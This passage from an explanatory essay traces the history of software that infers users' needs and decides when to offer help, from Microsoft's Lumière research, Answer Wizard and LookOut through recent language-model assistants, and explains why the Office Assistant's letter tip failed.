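Users could also type a question in their own words. Someone who asks for help is trying to be understood, which gave Lumière the same advantage as Allen's railway clerk. But users often did not know the software's vocabulary. In *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries*, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013; first published in 1998) give the example of someone who asks Excel for help with a "graph" and gets no results because the help index lists only "chart".

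The researchers wanted something more general than a list of synonyms, because people with different problems can use the same word. They asked usability specialists to list the words people might use for each problem and estimate how likely each word was to appear in a question about that problem. Their first version, developed with the Office group in 1993, covered about 600 terms and about 40 Excel problems. Microsoft then expanded it into the Answer Wizard.

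To keep the work manageable, Heckerman and Horvitz made four assumptions:

- The user has only one problem at a time.
- The order of the words doesn't matter.
- The program can ignore words that are not on its list.
- Once the problem is fixed, the presence of one word does not make any other word more or less likely.

The program could then score each help topic with a simple form of Bayes' rule:

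score = P(topic) × P(word | topic) for each listed word in the question × (1 − P(word | topic)) for each listed word not in the question

Here P(topic) is the probability, before the user types anything, that they need the topic. Hobson, Horvitz and colleagues' patent on the Answer Wizard's method, *On-line help method and system utilizing free text query*, gives sample values of 0.05 for "create a new chart" and 0.01 for "edit a custom chart using a macro" (a macro is a stored series of commands).

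The specialists estimated probabilities only for words they considered relevant to a topic. For all other words, the program used a small default called the leak probability. If it had used zero, a single unexpected word would have ruled out the right topic.

Suppose that "chart" has a probability of 0.6 for both of these topics. "Macro" has a probability of 0.5 for the second topic, but the specialists did not connect it to the first, so there it has a leak probability of 0.001. These word probabilities are invented. Considering only these two words, the scores are:

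| Question contains | Create a new chart | Edit a custom chart using a macro |
|---|---|---|
| "chart" only | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.999 ≈ 0.03 | 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.003 |
| "chart" and "macro" | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.00003 | 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.003 |

With "chart" alone, the more common topic scores ten times higher. Adding "macro" puts the rarer topic ahead by a factor of 100.

Testing revealed cases where the wrong topics rose to the top of the list, so the researchers added knowledge about language. They grouped words that people used in the same way, such as "delete", "erase", "kill" and "get rid of". They also used small words such as "this" and "a" as evidence. Someone who mentions "this chart" already has one, while someone who asks about "a chart" probably wants to make one. Using this distinction stopped the program from recommending topics about creating charts to people who wanted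 to modify one. Other rules distinguished "print" as a verb from "print" as a noun, and "Word" the program from the common noun "word".

The method still depended on the specialists anticipating the user's vocabulary. If they had not listed "elephants" as a name for paragraph marks, the program would have ignored the most important word in Sinofsky's question about hiding them. Because it ignored word order, the program also could not distinguish a question about putting a chart into a table from one about putting a table into a chart.

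Anticipating vocabulary took a lot of work. The Office 95 version had more than 1,000 topics, 5,000 terms and 145,000 connections between them for the word processor alone. A full-time specialist completed about 40 topics a week, so 1,000 topics would take one person about 25 weeks. Microsoft then adapted the English version for twelve other languages, each of which took one person about a month. Heckerman and Horvitz thought the effort was reasonable for software with millions of users, but not for something as large and varied as the web.

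### Combining words and actions

When a user typed a question, Lumière had two sets of probabilities for the same needs, one based on the user's actions and one on the words. It multiplied them together, with a weight that could give one source more influence, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. Here is an invented example with equal weights:

| Need | From actions | From words | Product | Combined |
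|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting cells | 50% | 20% | 0.10 | 30% |
| Changing a chart | 30% | 70% | 0.21 | 64% |
| Printing | 20% | 10% | 0.02 | 6% |

The actions alone favour formatting, but the words favour charts strongly enough to change the result. Both sets of probabilities may already reflect how common each need is, in which case multiplying them counts that information twice and gives common needs too much of an advantage.

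A user's recent actions are most useful when the user's question is vague. In one of the patent's examples, a user who has been changing the layout of a spreadsheet asks, "How do I make this look prettier?" The program takes those changes into account and puts automatic formatting at the top of its list, followed by topics such as alignment, borders and fonts.

### How accurate were the guesses?

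Horvitz and colleagues published no figures on how often Lumière correctly inferred a need from a user's actions, and no separate evaluation is known. Their paper and patent show the system working on examples the researchers chose. Horvitz mentions later usability studies of the Office Assistant's performance but does not give their results.

Microsoft required the Answer Wizard to include a good answer among its first five suggestions for at least 99% of a large set of typed test questions, which Microsoft specialists had collected from online forums, email and laboratory studies. Heckerman and Horvitz report that in studies with users, the first five suggestions included a good answer for about 75% of questions. Many failures occurred when people typed a single vague word instead of describing the problem as they would to a colleague.

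The 75% figure is the better guide to how well the program served its users, because the program had an advantage on the test questions, which the developers had used to find and fix problems. Users could rephrase a question up to three times, so the share who eventually found an answer may have been higher than 75%. Neither figure applies to the harder task of working out what someone wants when they haven't asked for anything.

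### Later systems that watch the screen

Horvitz returned to this task more than 30 years after Lumière began. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses large AI models to interpret screenshots, email and other records of what someone does on a computer. The system writes statements about the user in ordinary English, rather than choosing from a fixed list of problems, and gives each one a confidence score. After processing a wedding invitation, for example, it might assign full confidence to the statement that the user has been invited, and 0.4 to the statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. It can make the second inference without a specialist having connected weddings with suits in advance.

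As a counterpart to Lumière's fading evidence, the system also gives each statement a number for how quickly it will go out of date, so that "is a Ph.D. student" lasts longer than "is debugging a memory leak".

Unlike the Lumière team, Shaikh and colleagues measured how accurate their inferences from people's behavior were. They built models from the email of 18 participants and asked the participants to judge the models' statements. They rated 76% of all statements as accurate, and 100% of those with the highest confidence score. This supports using confidence to decide which inferences to act on, although an accurate statement about someone does not necessarily identify anything that would help them.

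*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap. It uses "needs" more broadly than the Lumière team did, to include the reasons behind what a person is doing. A student who asks a chatbot to do an assignment may also want to learn the subject, and finishing the assignment for them would serve the first goal but undermine the second. The system groups observations made over several days, infers a possible motive for each group, and looks for broader patterns among those motives.

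Zhao and colleagues compared its conclusions with those of the 2025 system on a scale from −3 to 3. Theirs scored much higher for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). They also built an assistant that used these conclusions to propose actions, and tested it with 12 people whose computer use they had observed for at least four days. Participants rated its proposals as significantly better at addressing their underlying needs and equally useful in the short term.

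## Deciding when to offer help

After estimating what a user needs, a program still has to decide whether to offer help. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies decision theory to this choice, proposing that the program act only if acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program can start the next step of a task.

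### The threshold probability

The user either wants help or does not, and the program either offers it or stays silent, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Here are some invented values for an offer that covers part of the screen until the user closes it:

| | User wants help | User does not want help |
|---|---|---|
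| Program offers help | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Program stays silent | 0.5 | 1.0 |

For a user who wants help, the offer is better than silence by 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. This is the benefit, B. For a user who does not want help, the offer is worse than silence by 1.0 − 0.2, or 0.8. This is the cost, C. If p is the probability that the user wants help, then:

expected gain from offering = p × B − (1 − p) × C

The offer is worth making when the gain is above zero, which happens when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Solving for p gives the threshold probability:

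offer help if p > C / (B + C)

With B = 0.4 and C = 0.8, the threshold is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.67. Suppose the program can instead display a small note at the edge of the screen. The note is just as useful to someone who wants it, but it is easy to ignore, so C falls to 0.1. The threshold is then 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2.

The spreadsheet user in the telephone example, who searched the menus and then paused, had a 0.625 probability of wanting help. A program that can offer help only by covering the screen should leave this user alone, because the offer has an expected gain of −0.05. Displaying the small note has an expected gain of about 0.21, so a program that can display it should.

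If the program could detect whether the user was on the phone, its estimate would change to 36% or 74%. The offer that covers the screen is worth making at 74% but not at 36%, while the note is worth displaying at either estimate. A program that can offer help unobtrusively can therefore manage with less accurate inference.

The threshold also changes with the situation. Horvitz pointed out that unwanted help is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, and less disruptive on a large screen, where it may not cover the user's work. Going without help may be worse for a user in a hurry, which raises B and lowers the threshold. But a user in a hurry may resent a useless interruption more, so the threshold could move either way.

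B depends on the quality of the help. If a program correctly infers that someone is writing a letter but offers a complicated wizard that few letter writers want, B might be only 0.05. Even the small note would then need a probability of 67%.

### Asking before acting

A program that can do the user's task as well as offer advice about it can ask before acting. Horvitz noted that an unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, while asking about a wanted action is usually a little worse than just doing it. This produces two thresholds, one between silence and asking and another between asking and acting.

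Suppose that acting has the earlier values of B = 0.4 and C = 0.8, while asking a question has a benefit of 0.3 if the guess is right and a cost of 0.1 if it is wrong. Asking is better than silence when p is above 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25%. Compared with asking, acting adds 0.1 of benefit if the guess is right and 0.7 of cost if it is wrong, so acting is better only when p is above 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 87.5%. Between 25% and 87.5%, the program should ask.

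### When users seldom want help

People using software spend most of their time not wanting help, which makes interrupting them at the right moment difficult even for an accurate program. Suppose that users want help at 1% of moments. A detector catches 90% of these, and gives a false alarm at 5% of the other moments. Out of 10,000 moments:

| | Detector signals | Detector does not signal |
|---|---|---|
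| User wants help (100 moments) | 90 | 10 |
| User does not want help (9,900 moments) | 495 | 9,405 |

The program would interrupt 585 times and be right 90 times, or about 15%. This is below even the 20% threshold for the easily ignored note, so users would be better off if the program never interrupted them.

Catching more of the moments when users want help would barely improve this, because a detector that caught all 100 would still be right in only 17% of its interruptions. Reducing false alarms would help much more. With the original 90% detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 3.6% to justify the note, and to about 0.45% to justify the offer that covers the screen.

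### Lumière's controls

Lumière's designers let users set the threshold. Each window that offered help included a "volume control", a slider they could move towards "bother me less" or "bother me more". Users did not have to say in numbers how bad an unwanted offer was or how good a wanted one was, but every setting implied a ratio between the two. Someone who set the threshold at 80% was treating an unwanted offer as four times as bad as a wanted offer was good.

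Other features made wrong offers less disruptive. As Horvitz explains on the project's web page, the advice appeared in a small window that did not take focus from the spreadsheet, so the user could keep typing there. If the user did not point at the window or use it, the words "Sorry for the Bother..." appeared in its title bar and it closed. Lumière therefore treated silence as a refusal, unlike DWIM, which usually assumed approval when a timeout expired. Lumière then made no further offers until its list of the most likely topics changed.

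In the Wizard of Oz study, even irrelevant advice distracted users. This is a reason to doubt that a window that is easy to ignore hardly disturbs users, since they may not ignore it.

Lumière could also save its advice for the end of a session, a feature Horvitz and colleagues called the "help backgrounder". During the session, it counted how often the probability of each need passed a set level. It then recommended reading on the subjects that had come up most, leaving out any the user had already looked up. This advice did little harm when it was wrong, but it came too late to help with the task that had caused the trouble.

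### LookOut

Horvitz used LookOut as an example in his 1999 paper. LookOut added automatic scheduling to Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Without it, a user who received an invitation to lunch had to open the calendar, find the day, and enter the time and subject. LookOut tried to do this for them.

When the user opened a message, LookOut first estimated the probability that they would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort texts into categories. Horvitz's team had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

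LookOut then compared the probability with its two thresholds to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or act on its own. When it acted, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar, and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. It interpreted dates relative to the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in a message from yesterday meant today. Users could change the thresholds directly or enter their own utilities for the outcomes.

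The training messages may have made LookOut too confident. Half of them concerned scheduling, but the share in most people's mail is probably much lower. Suppose it is one message in ten, or odds of 1 to 9. If a classifier trained on an even mix gives a new message a 75% probability of concerning scheduling, the evidence in that message triples the odds. The correct odds are then 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Horvitz does not mention a correction for this, but LookOut continued to learn from each user's mail by recording whether they opened the calendar soon after reading a message.

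#### Making wrong guesses less costly

Several of Horvitz's twelve principles for mixed-initiative systems concern what should happen when a guess is wrong or uncertain. One is to do less when the evidence is weak. If a message suggested meeting "later in the week", LookOut opened the calendar to that week and left the user to choose a day and time. That view was likely to be useful, whereas the user would have had to notice and correct a wrong time.

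Another principle is to make help easy to refuse. In one of its modes, LookOut used an animated character that asked questions aloud and recognized spoken answers. If the user said "not now" or "go away", the character nodded and disappeared. If the user did not answer, it made an apologetic gesture and left. It waited longer for an answer when LookOut had estimated that the user was more likely to want the service.

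Users could also start LookOut themselves by clicking an icon that was always on the screen. This makes failing to offer help less harmful, because a user who wants help can get it with a click. In the formula, B is smaller and the threshold is higher, so the program can interrupt less often. For example, if the harm of an unwanted offer were 0.1 and the icon reduced B from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold would rise from 20% to 50%.

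For users who wanted no interruptions, LookOut had a manual mode in which it acted only when they clicked its icon. They could set it to show a red check mark on the icon whenever it would otherwise have acted, and could point at the icon to see what it would have done.

LookOut also tried not to make good offers too early. Horvitz's team recorded how long several people spent on a message before opening the calendar. People took longer over longer messages, although the delay levelled off for very long ones. LookOut used this relationship to decide how long to wait before offering help, and could learn a separate one for each user.

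LookOut's task was easier than Lumière's because it had one main goal to recognise and worked from messages whose senders were trying to make a request clear to the recipient. Horvitz's paper explains how to design for wrong guesses, but it does not report how often LookOut guessed right or how users reacted to its offers.

### Direct manipulation or agents

The 1999 paper was partly a response to a dispute about whether software should take the initiative at all. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated this at two conferences in 1997, and the magazine *interactions* published excerpts that year as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

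Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the results immediately and can reverse each step, as when they drag a file into a folder. He wanted people to understand what was on the screen, predict what the system would do and feel in control, so that they would take responsibility for their decisions. A press release from CHI (1997), the human-computer interaction conference that hosted the second debate, added that most people want a sense of accomplishment.

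Shneiderman thought designers should make more use of people's ability to spot patterns by eye. One example was a chart of how long each of 4,700 young offenders had waited for a decision on their treatment. The researchers noticed unexpected lines of dots and suspected a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found groups of people arrested on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman argued that it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a chart.

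Maes defined a software agent as a program that learns a person's habits and interests, adapts as they change, takes the initiative, and keeps running while the person does other things. Letizia, an agent that Henry Lieberman built in Maes's laboratory, recorded keywords from the web pages its user visited and followed links ahead of the user to find related pages.

Maes argued that direct manipulation suited the computers of twenty years earlier, when a trained user worked with a limited number of files and nothing moved unless the user moved it. The web was vast, disorganised and always changing, and many of its users had no training and more tasks than they could track. People with too much work delegate some of it to assistants, and Maes expected computer users to do the same.

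Maes also suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Someone had borrowed the camera to photograph the debate, and Shneiderman later found almost all the pictures were out of focus. The photographer had not known that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman took this as evidence that agents do not always do what people expect and that using them well takes some knowledge. It was also unclear whether the photographer, the manufacturer, or Shneiderman, who had not explained the camera, was responsible.

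Shneiderman and Maes drew their best examples from different kinds of work. Shneiderman's charts helped people who were giving their full attention to exploring a fixed collection of data, while Maes's agents watched for things that people had no time to look for. Neither kind of example settles what a program should do for someone in the middle of writing a letter or filling in a spreadsheet, who is paying attention but may not know which command to use.

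Horvitz tried to combine the approaches. He warned designers against using complex reasoning to patch a badly designed interface, but also against giving up automation that could save people real effort. LookOut produced ordinary calendar views and appointments that users could edit as if they had created them, which gave users the control over the result that Shneiderman demanded. But users had no easy way to predict which messages would bring up an offer, and LookOut's continued learning could change which ones did.

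### Assistants that use language models

Large language models can interpret documents and code that Lumière could not represent. Several recent studies have tested assistants that use these models to offer help without being asked. The assistants' suggestions are often useful, but interruptions still distract users.

Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, asked 18 computer science students to complete three programming tasks, each with a different version of an assistant that used GPT-4. One version mostly waited for requests. Another could also send messages and edit the code on its own initiative. The third added a cursor showing where the assistant was working and conversations attached to particular lines of code. After each task, the students rated how disruptive the assistant was, from 1 to 7.

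| Version | Disruption rating | Average time to interpret a response |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for requests | 1.56 | 34.5 seconds |
| Took the initiative | 4.61 | 19.8 seconds |
| Took the initiative, with cursor and local conversations | 3.78 | 18.7 seconds |

Students needed less time to interpret responses from the two versions that took the initiative, but did not finish their tasks significantly faster. The difference in disruption between these two versions was not statistically significant.

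The assistants took the initiative 398 times. Students engaged with the help in 53% of cases and ignored or missed it in 35%, and the researchers classed the other 12% as disruptions. If engagement is a rough sign that a student wanted help, 53% would justify the easily ignored note in the earlier example, but not the offer that covers the screen.

Pauses, one of the clues Lumière used, were a poor cue for offering help in a programming assistant for students. The assistant offered help after 30 seconds without activity, on the theory that an idle student was stuck or had attention to spare. Students said they were usually thinking hard then and preferred to ask for help themselves if they couldn't solve the problem. They responded better when the assistant offered help after they had run their program or pasted in several lines of code.

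*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), presented at the same 2025 conference, tested how much the frequency of suggestions mattered. Each of 65 students spent 20 minutes programming with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three versions that also made suggestions. All four assistants used GPT-4o. The students passed 12% to 18% more test cases with the versions that made suggestions. Part of this gain may have come from those versions' access to the student's code, which the ordinary assistant lacked.

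In a study by Chen and colleagues, 80% and 90% of students in two of the groups preferred the assistant that made suggestions to the ordinary one. In the group with the "persistent" version, only 47% did, and students called it distracting and annoying, although they passed about 12% more test cases with it than with the ordinary assistant. The persistent version waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and displayed five at a time instead of three. It also lacked some of the instructions that guided the model's suggestions, so frequency alone may not explain the lower preference.

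Similarly, in *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a study of a video game assistant, four of ten players complained about advice that appeared before they had finished a move, but they rarely objected to what it said. Several of them liked the assistant's explanations when they had asked for them. The study calls this problem with timing the "Clippy failure mode".

Better timing reduces the problem. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed 15 professional programmers during five days of normal work, without a control group. The programmers engaged with 52% of offers that appeared just after they had committed code (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history). When an offer came after they had rejected an AI edit, they engaged with only 31% and dismissed 62%. One programmer compared these offers to advertising. Many already had a clear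 idea of what they wanted to do by then, so rejecting an edit didn't necessarily mean they still needed help.

Another approach is to limit the total number of interruptions. The threshold formula treats each offer separately, although the tenth question in an hour is probably more annoying than the first. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested limits on how many questions an AI agent could ask, mainly using simulated users. Agents limited to one to three questions kept 86% to 94% of their task score and cut a measure of the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%. But they kept only 49% to 80% of the improvement that came from asking questions.

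The most restrained assistant was a mathematics tutor that used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 117 adults to three versions of the tutor while they solved calculus problems on paper. The first version could not see their work. The second could see it through a phone camera when they asked a question. The third also checked it regularly and could speak without being asked.

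The tutor that could speak first was instructed to wait unless it had a clear reason to intervene, and not to treat a pause alone as a sign that someone was stuck. It waited after 96% of its 5,047 checks and sent 167 unrequested messages, about four per person. Of these, 157 pointed out a visible mistake. People who received unrequested messages mostly disagreed that the messages had interrupted their work, rating that statement 2.45 out of 7 on average.

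The tutor was much better received than the programming assistants, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the newer model. The tutor also interrupted less often and, like DWIM, acted mainly on errors, which are stronger evidence than a pause that someone needs help. Kotalwar and colleagues suggest that the small number of messages may be enough to explain why people accepted them. They detected no difference in how much the three groups learned.

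The tutor also sometimes stayed silent when it should have offered help. Twelve participants whose tutor could speak first said they wanted it to do so more often, and eleven of them had already received unrequested help. Another participant wanted it to point out mistakes without being asked, but not to suggest the next step.

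## What Microsoft shipped as the Office Assistant

Microsoft built only part of Lumière into the Office Assistant. The Assistant used Bayesian methods to estimate what users needed when they asked for help, but its unprompted interruptions followed a separate set of simple rules. The letter tip, which made the Assistant notorious, was one of these interruptions.

### The prototype and the product

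Horvitz and colleagues compared the two systems near the end of their paper:

| | Lumière's Excel prototype | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems in one program | Up to thousands of goals in each program, with shallower models |
| User's skill | Kept a lasting profile and estimated competence | Used no lasting profile and did not estimate competence |
| Actions | Combined clicks, keystrokes and pauses into patterns over time | Considered a small set of simple actions |
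| Older actions | Gave them less weight as they aged | Considered only the most recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined the words with the user's actions | Interpreted the words alone |
| When it displayed its guesses | On request, or when the user seemed likely enough to want help | Only on request |

The Assistant covered far more of each program than Lumière did. Experts had estimated Lumière's probabilities by hand, and doing so in the same detail for thousands of goals would have taken a great deal of work. That may be why Microsoft used shallower models, though Horvitz and colleagues give no reason. Although its models were shallower, the Assistant used many variables describing the current document and view.

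The Assistant could make some guesses from a few recent actions, as Sinofsky describes in *More about learning from the past*, a Microsoft blog post written during the development of Office 2007. If a user clicked Print, cancelled, clicked Print again and then clicked the Assistant, it would suggest help with printing. A record of only a few actions is less useful when someone has spent several minutes trying different ways to line up a table. The Assistant also had no user profile, so it could not give an expert and a beginner different suggestions if they had done the same things.

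Unlike Lumière, the Assistant used only the user's words to interpret a vague question, such as how to make a spreadsheet "look prettier". It would have given the same answer whether the user had been changing the layout or working on a chart.

Press coverage sometimes credited Office with abilities that only the prototype had. The Los Angeles Times reported that the latest version based its help partly on the user's past experience, but the Assistant did not record that experience.

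### The rules behind the tips

On the project's web page, Horvitz writes that the Office team added "a relatively simple rule-based system" to make the character appear with tips. Such a rule displays a particular tip when the user's actions match a pattern. Unlike Lumière's method, it doesn't estimate how likely the user is to want help.

Microsoft's *Assistant Object Members*, a reference for programmers, lists separate settings for help on request and for tips. One, called GuessHelp, controlled whether the Assistant proposed help topics when the user clicked it or pressed F1. Others controlled tips about features, keyboard shortcuts and the mouse. Each was either on or off. Unlike Lumière's slider, none of them set how confident the program had to be before it interrupted.

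### The letter tip

A Microsoft support article for Word 97 uses the greeting "Dear Mom," to explain the letter tip. The sequence went like this:

1. The user types the greeting and presses Enter.
2. The line matches the rule's pattern, which is "Dear" or "To", followed by a name and then a comma or colon.
3. The Assistant appears, displays a message that the user seems to be writing a letter, and offers help.
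4. The user either accepts or goes on typing without help.
5. If the user accepts, Word opens the Letter Wizard.

The wizard prompted for much more than the user had typed so far. An O'Reilly guide to Word 2000 describes a choice of four page designs (Elegant, Contemporary, Normal and Professional) and separate tabs for the recipient, the sender and other parts of the letter. The wizard also offered a list of greetings, although the user had just typed one. According to the guide, opening a letter template directly was generally easier.

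The Assistant's guess that the user was writing a letter was usually right, because few other documents begin with "Dear" and a name. But "To All Board Members:" could start a memo, and a novelist might be writing a letter for a character to send.

The guess about what the user needed was much weaker, because everyone who triggered the rule got the same offer of a wizard. Someone writing a first job application might want to know where the address goes, someone inviting 200 people to a wedding might want Word to fill in the names, and many letter writers need no help at all.

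Some users made the same distinction. Tuohy (2004), in a mailing-list message titled *IA and the MS Office Paperclip*, granted that the Assistant might recognise a letter but complained that it usually had no idea "exactly what I was trying to do". A user who posted *Letter wizard* on a help forum liked the Assistant's help with unfamiliar tasks and had left it on for that reason. But this user needed no help with the many letters they wrote, and wanted to know how to turn off only the offer to help with letters.

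Microsoft has published no figures on how often people accepted the offer. The evidence that people usually didn't want it consists of complaints like these and Sinofsky's statement that most of the wizard's options went unused.

The Assistant could have made the tip less of a nuisance by keeping a record of refusals. Suppose that one letter writer in ten likes the wizard and wants it for half of their letters, while the other nine never want it. The first offer then has a 5% chance of being welcome. Someone who likes the wizard has a one in eight chance of refusing it three times in a row, so three refusals lower the odds that a user likes it from 1:9 to 1:72. A fourth offer then has about a 0.7% chance of being welcome. A fixed rule would still make that offer unless the user had found the setting to stop it.

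The Assistant also made Word's offer harder to ignore. Sinofsky writes in Hardcore Software that Word was already advertising its letter-writing feature in a yellow bar across the top of the screen, so the team thought it would be acceptable for the Assistant to do the same. He now calls the letter tip "really the mistake". The guess and the wizard were no worse than before, but an unwanted offer was more disruptive coming from an animated character than from a yellow bar.

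### Why Microsoft built it

The Assistant's character came from Microsoft Bob, which Microsoft launched for home computers in January 1995. Bob displayed a house where users clicked on objects to start tasks, such as a pad of paper to write a letter, and a cartoon dog acted as a guide. To complain to an airline about lost luggage, a user could start from a sample letter, and Bob would fill in the airline's address from a stored list. This was closer to what a letter writer might need than the Assistant's later tip, partly because Bob did not have to infer the letter's purpose.

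In *Bob and Beyond* (2010), Tandy Trower recalls the reasoning behind Bob. He ran Microsoft's user interface design services and reviewed the project for Bill Gates, then the head of the company. Karen Fries, one of Bob's leaders, compared modern software to a supermarket aisle with too many kinds of cereal. A good restaurant also has a long menu, but its waiters help people choose, and Fries wanted software to offer similar help.

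Fries drew on experiments by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University. In one, people took a survey on a computer and then evaluated the experience, either on the same computer or on a different one. They were more positive when they used the same one, much as people are more polite when they evaluate someone to their face. Nass and Reeves concluded that people treat computers socially even when they know they are using a machine. This is evidence that people will react socially to a character on the screen, but their reactions can be hostile as well as friendly.

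Bob sold badly. According to Trower, many people found it childish or condescending, and its guidance stopped whenever they needed a function available only in Windows. The Office group still adopted Bob's code for its help system. Sinofsky's team concluded from Bob's failure that it should not put the whole program inside a cartoon world, so it kept Office's ordinary menus and placed a character beside them.

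Sinofsky describes the team's plan for a software "guru" that would answer questions users asked in their own words, watch them work, and have a reassuring personality. The team also made the Assistant deliver routine messages, such as the prompt to save a file, because earlier kinds of help had been easy to overlook and the team wanted this one to be part of everyday work.

Gates repeatedly mocked the idea and called the character "the f*cking clown", which the programmers shortened to "tfc" as a label for the feature in their code. When the team demonstrated how the Assistant would guide a user through making a chart, Gates acted out a user clicking "clown next, next, clown next" and wishing the clown would go away. The team admitted that the number of clicks was the same as before, though they thought the character made the steps more approachable. Gates's objection was reasonable, since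 a character that presents the same steps saves the user no work.

Sinofsky says that the limited memory and disk space of computers at the time restricted the character to about two dozen animations. Hardware limits also meant the team had to keep it inside a small window, so it could not point to the menu command it was describing. In the comments on Hardcore Software, a former colleague says the Assistant was, relatively speaking, "dumb as a post" and had little data to work with.

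These limits may explain the shallower models and the short record of actions. They explain the omission of the profile less convincingly, because a list of the tasks someone has completed takes very little space.

### What the testing showed

Sinofsky says Microsoft ran usability studies of the Assistant from early 1994 onwards, repeated them in Japan and Europe, and surveyed people in shopping malls about which characters they preferred. Horvitz puts the usability testing for all of Office 97 at more than 25,000 hours. Sinofsky recalls that people who tested the Assistant were often surprised by it and praised it more than anyone would now believe. Technical users were often hostile and wanted to turn it off immediately, so the team added settings that let them.

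Office Watch's *Microsoft revises Clippy history* disputes this account. The newsletter, which covered Office 97 when it was new, says feedback was terrible throughout internal and external testing and that anyone who used the test version of Word for long hated the character.

Both accounts could be accurate. People in a usability study try a feature for an hour or two, often with tasks they find difficult, while people who test an early version use it for their own work over weeks or months. A tip that seems charming at first can become infuriating with repetition, and only the second group would have seen the same tip many times. Microsoft has not published the test results. Sinofsky wrote in the blog post that reviewers later panned the Assistant almost universally, but said in a later interview with Notion, a software company, that many reviews had been quite positive.

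### Horvitz and Sinofsky on what went wrong

Horvitz and Sinofsky disagree about why the Assistant failed. Horvitz points to what Microsoft left out. The Lumière researchers "had been concerned" when they heard about the tip rules, because they expected the tips to distract people. They hoped later versions would use their Bayesian method for deciding when to interrupt, along with windows that users did not have to close. Horvitz does not say whether the researchers told the Office team of their concern, though people often retell this as a warning that Microsoft ignored.

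Sinofsky thinks the inference was not good enough. Office had so many commands, and users had so many choices at any moment, that the system could not make truly helpful guesses. The hardest part was deciding when to step in, which is also hard for a human expert. The researcher behind the Bayesian technology told *The Economist* that the trouble came from using too little of it. This hurt Sinofsky, who considered the Assistant "as much their work as our work".

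Horvitz has the better explanation for the letter tip, which came from the rules rather than the Bayesian models. Sinofsky regards that tip as the crucial mistake. Trower suggests that the Assistant's mixed reception was partly due to the Office team's own choice of which tasks it would offer to help with. Luke Swartz, a Stanford student who interviewed Word users for a thesis on the Assistant, named the letter feature as its main fault, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*.

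Sinofsky's explanation fits the help that users requested. The Bayesian models produced those suggestions, so if the suggestions were often useless, the tip rules were not the cause. But these were the simplified models, without a profile or patterns of actions over time, so their weaknesses are poor evidence against Lumière's full method. There is also no evidence that the full method would have worked throughout Office. Lumière covered only one program, and even the experts in the Wizard of Oz study had struggled with that one.

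Using Bayesian methods to decide when to interrupt would probably have made the Assistant quieter and spared users much of the annoyance. It probably wouldn't have improved the Assistant's guesses, so the Assistant would still have fallen far short of the guru Sinofsky's team wanted. According to press coverage a few years later, Microsoft rejected the Bayesian method because it was too cautious and a cruder one made the character appear more often. If that is true, Microsoft accepted more unwanted interruptions to make the feature more noticeable.

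Microsoft could have tested Horvitz's explanation by giving two similar groups of users the same Assistant for several weeks, one with the tip rules and the other with Bayesian control, and counting how many offers each group accepted, dismissed or turned off. To test Sinofsky's, it could have compared the shipped models with Lumière's fuller ones on the same tasks and recorded how often each suggested something the user needed. Messages and test reports from 1994 to 1996 might show why the team made its choices and whether the researchers objected at the time.

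Almost none of this evidence is public. The available sources are the researchers' descriptions of both systems, their patents, and the recollections of people with reputations at stake. The Answer Wizard's user-study results concern typed questions, so they do not show how well the Assistant could infer needs from actions.

### Off by default, then gone

The letter tip remained in the next version of Office. Microsoft's *WD2000*, a support article for Word 2000, describes the same offer after the same "Dear Mom" greeting and explains how to turn it off.

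On April 11, 2001, Microsoft announced that the Assistant would be off by default in Office XP, due on May 31, though users could turn it back on (Microsoft, 2001). Lisa Gurry, a product manager, said the new version was so easy to use that Clippy was "no longer necessary, or useful". Microsoft credited new features such as task panes, which displayed common commands beside the document.

Chris Pratley, a Microsoft manager, later gave a less flattering reason. *Clippy and User Experience* (Kennedy, 2004) quotes him as writing that about half of users liked the Assistant, but that this was not enough when many of the others strongly disliked it. Pratley added that Office XP fixed problems that had sometimes made the character come back, which supports Office Watch's complaint that the off switch in Office 97 had not worked properly. His explanation is more believable than the one in the announcement,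 which advertised a new product and did not mention how many people disliked the old one.

Despite the publicity, the 2001 change affected only the default setting of a single checkbox, and the Assistant stayed in Office for another six years, according to a 2011 column in Microsoft's MSDN Magazine. From Office 2003 onwards, the standard installation left it out, according to an O'Reilly programming guide.

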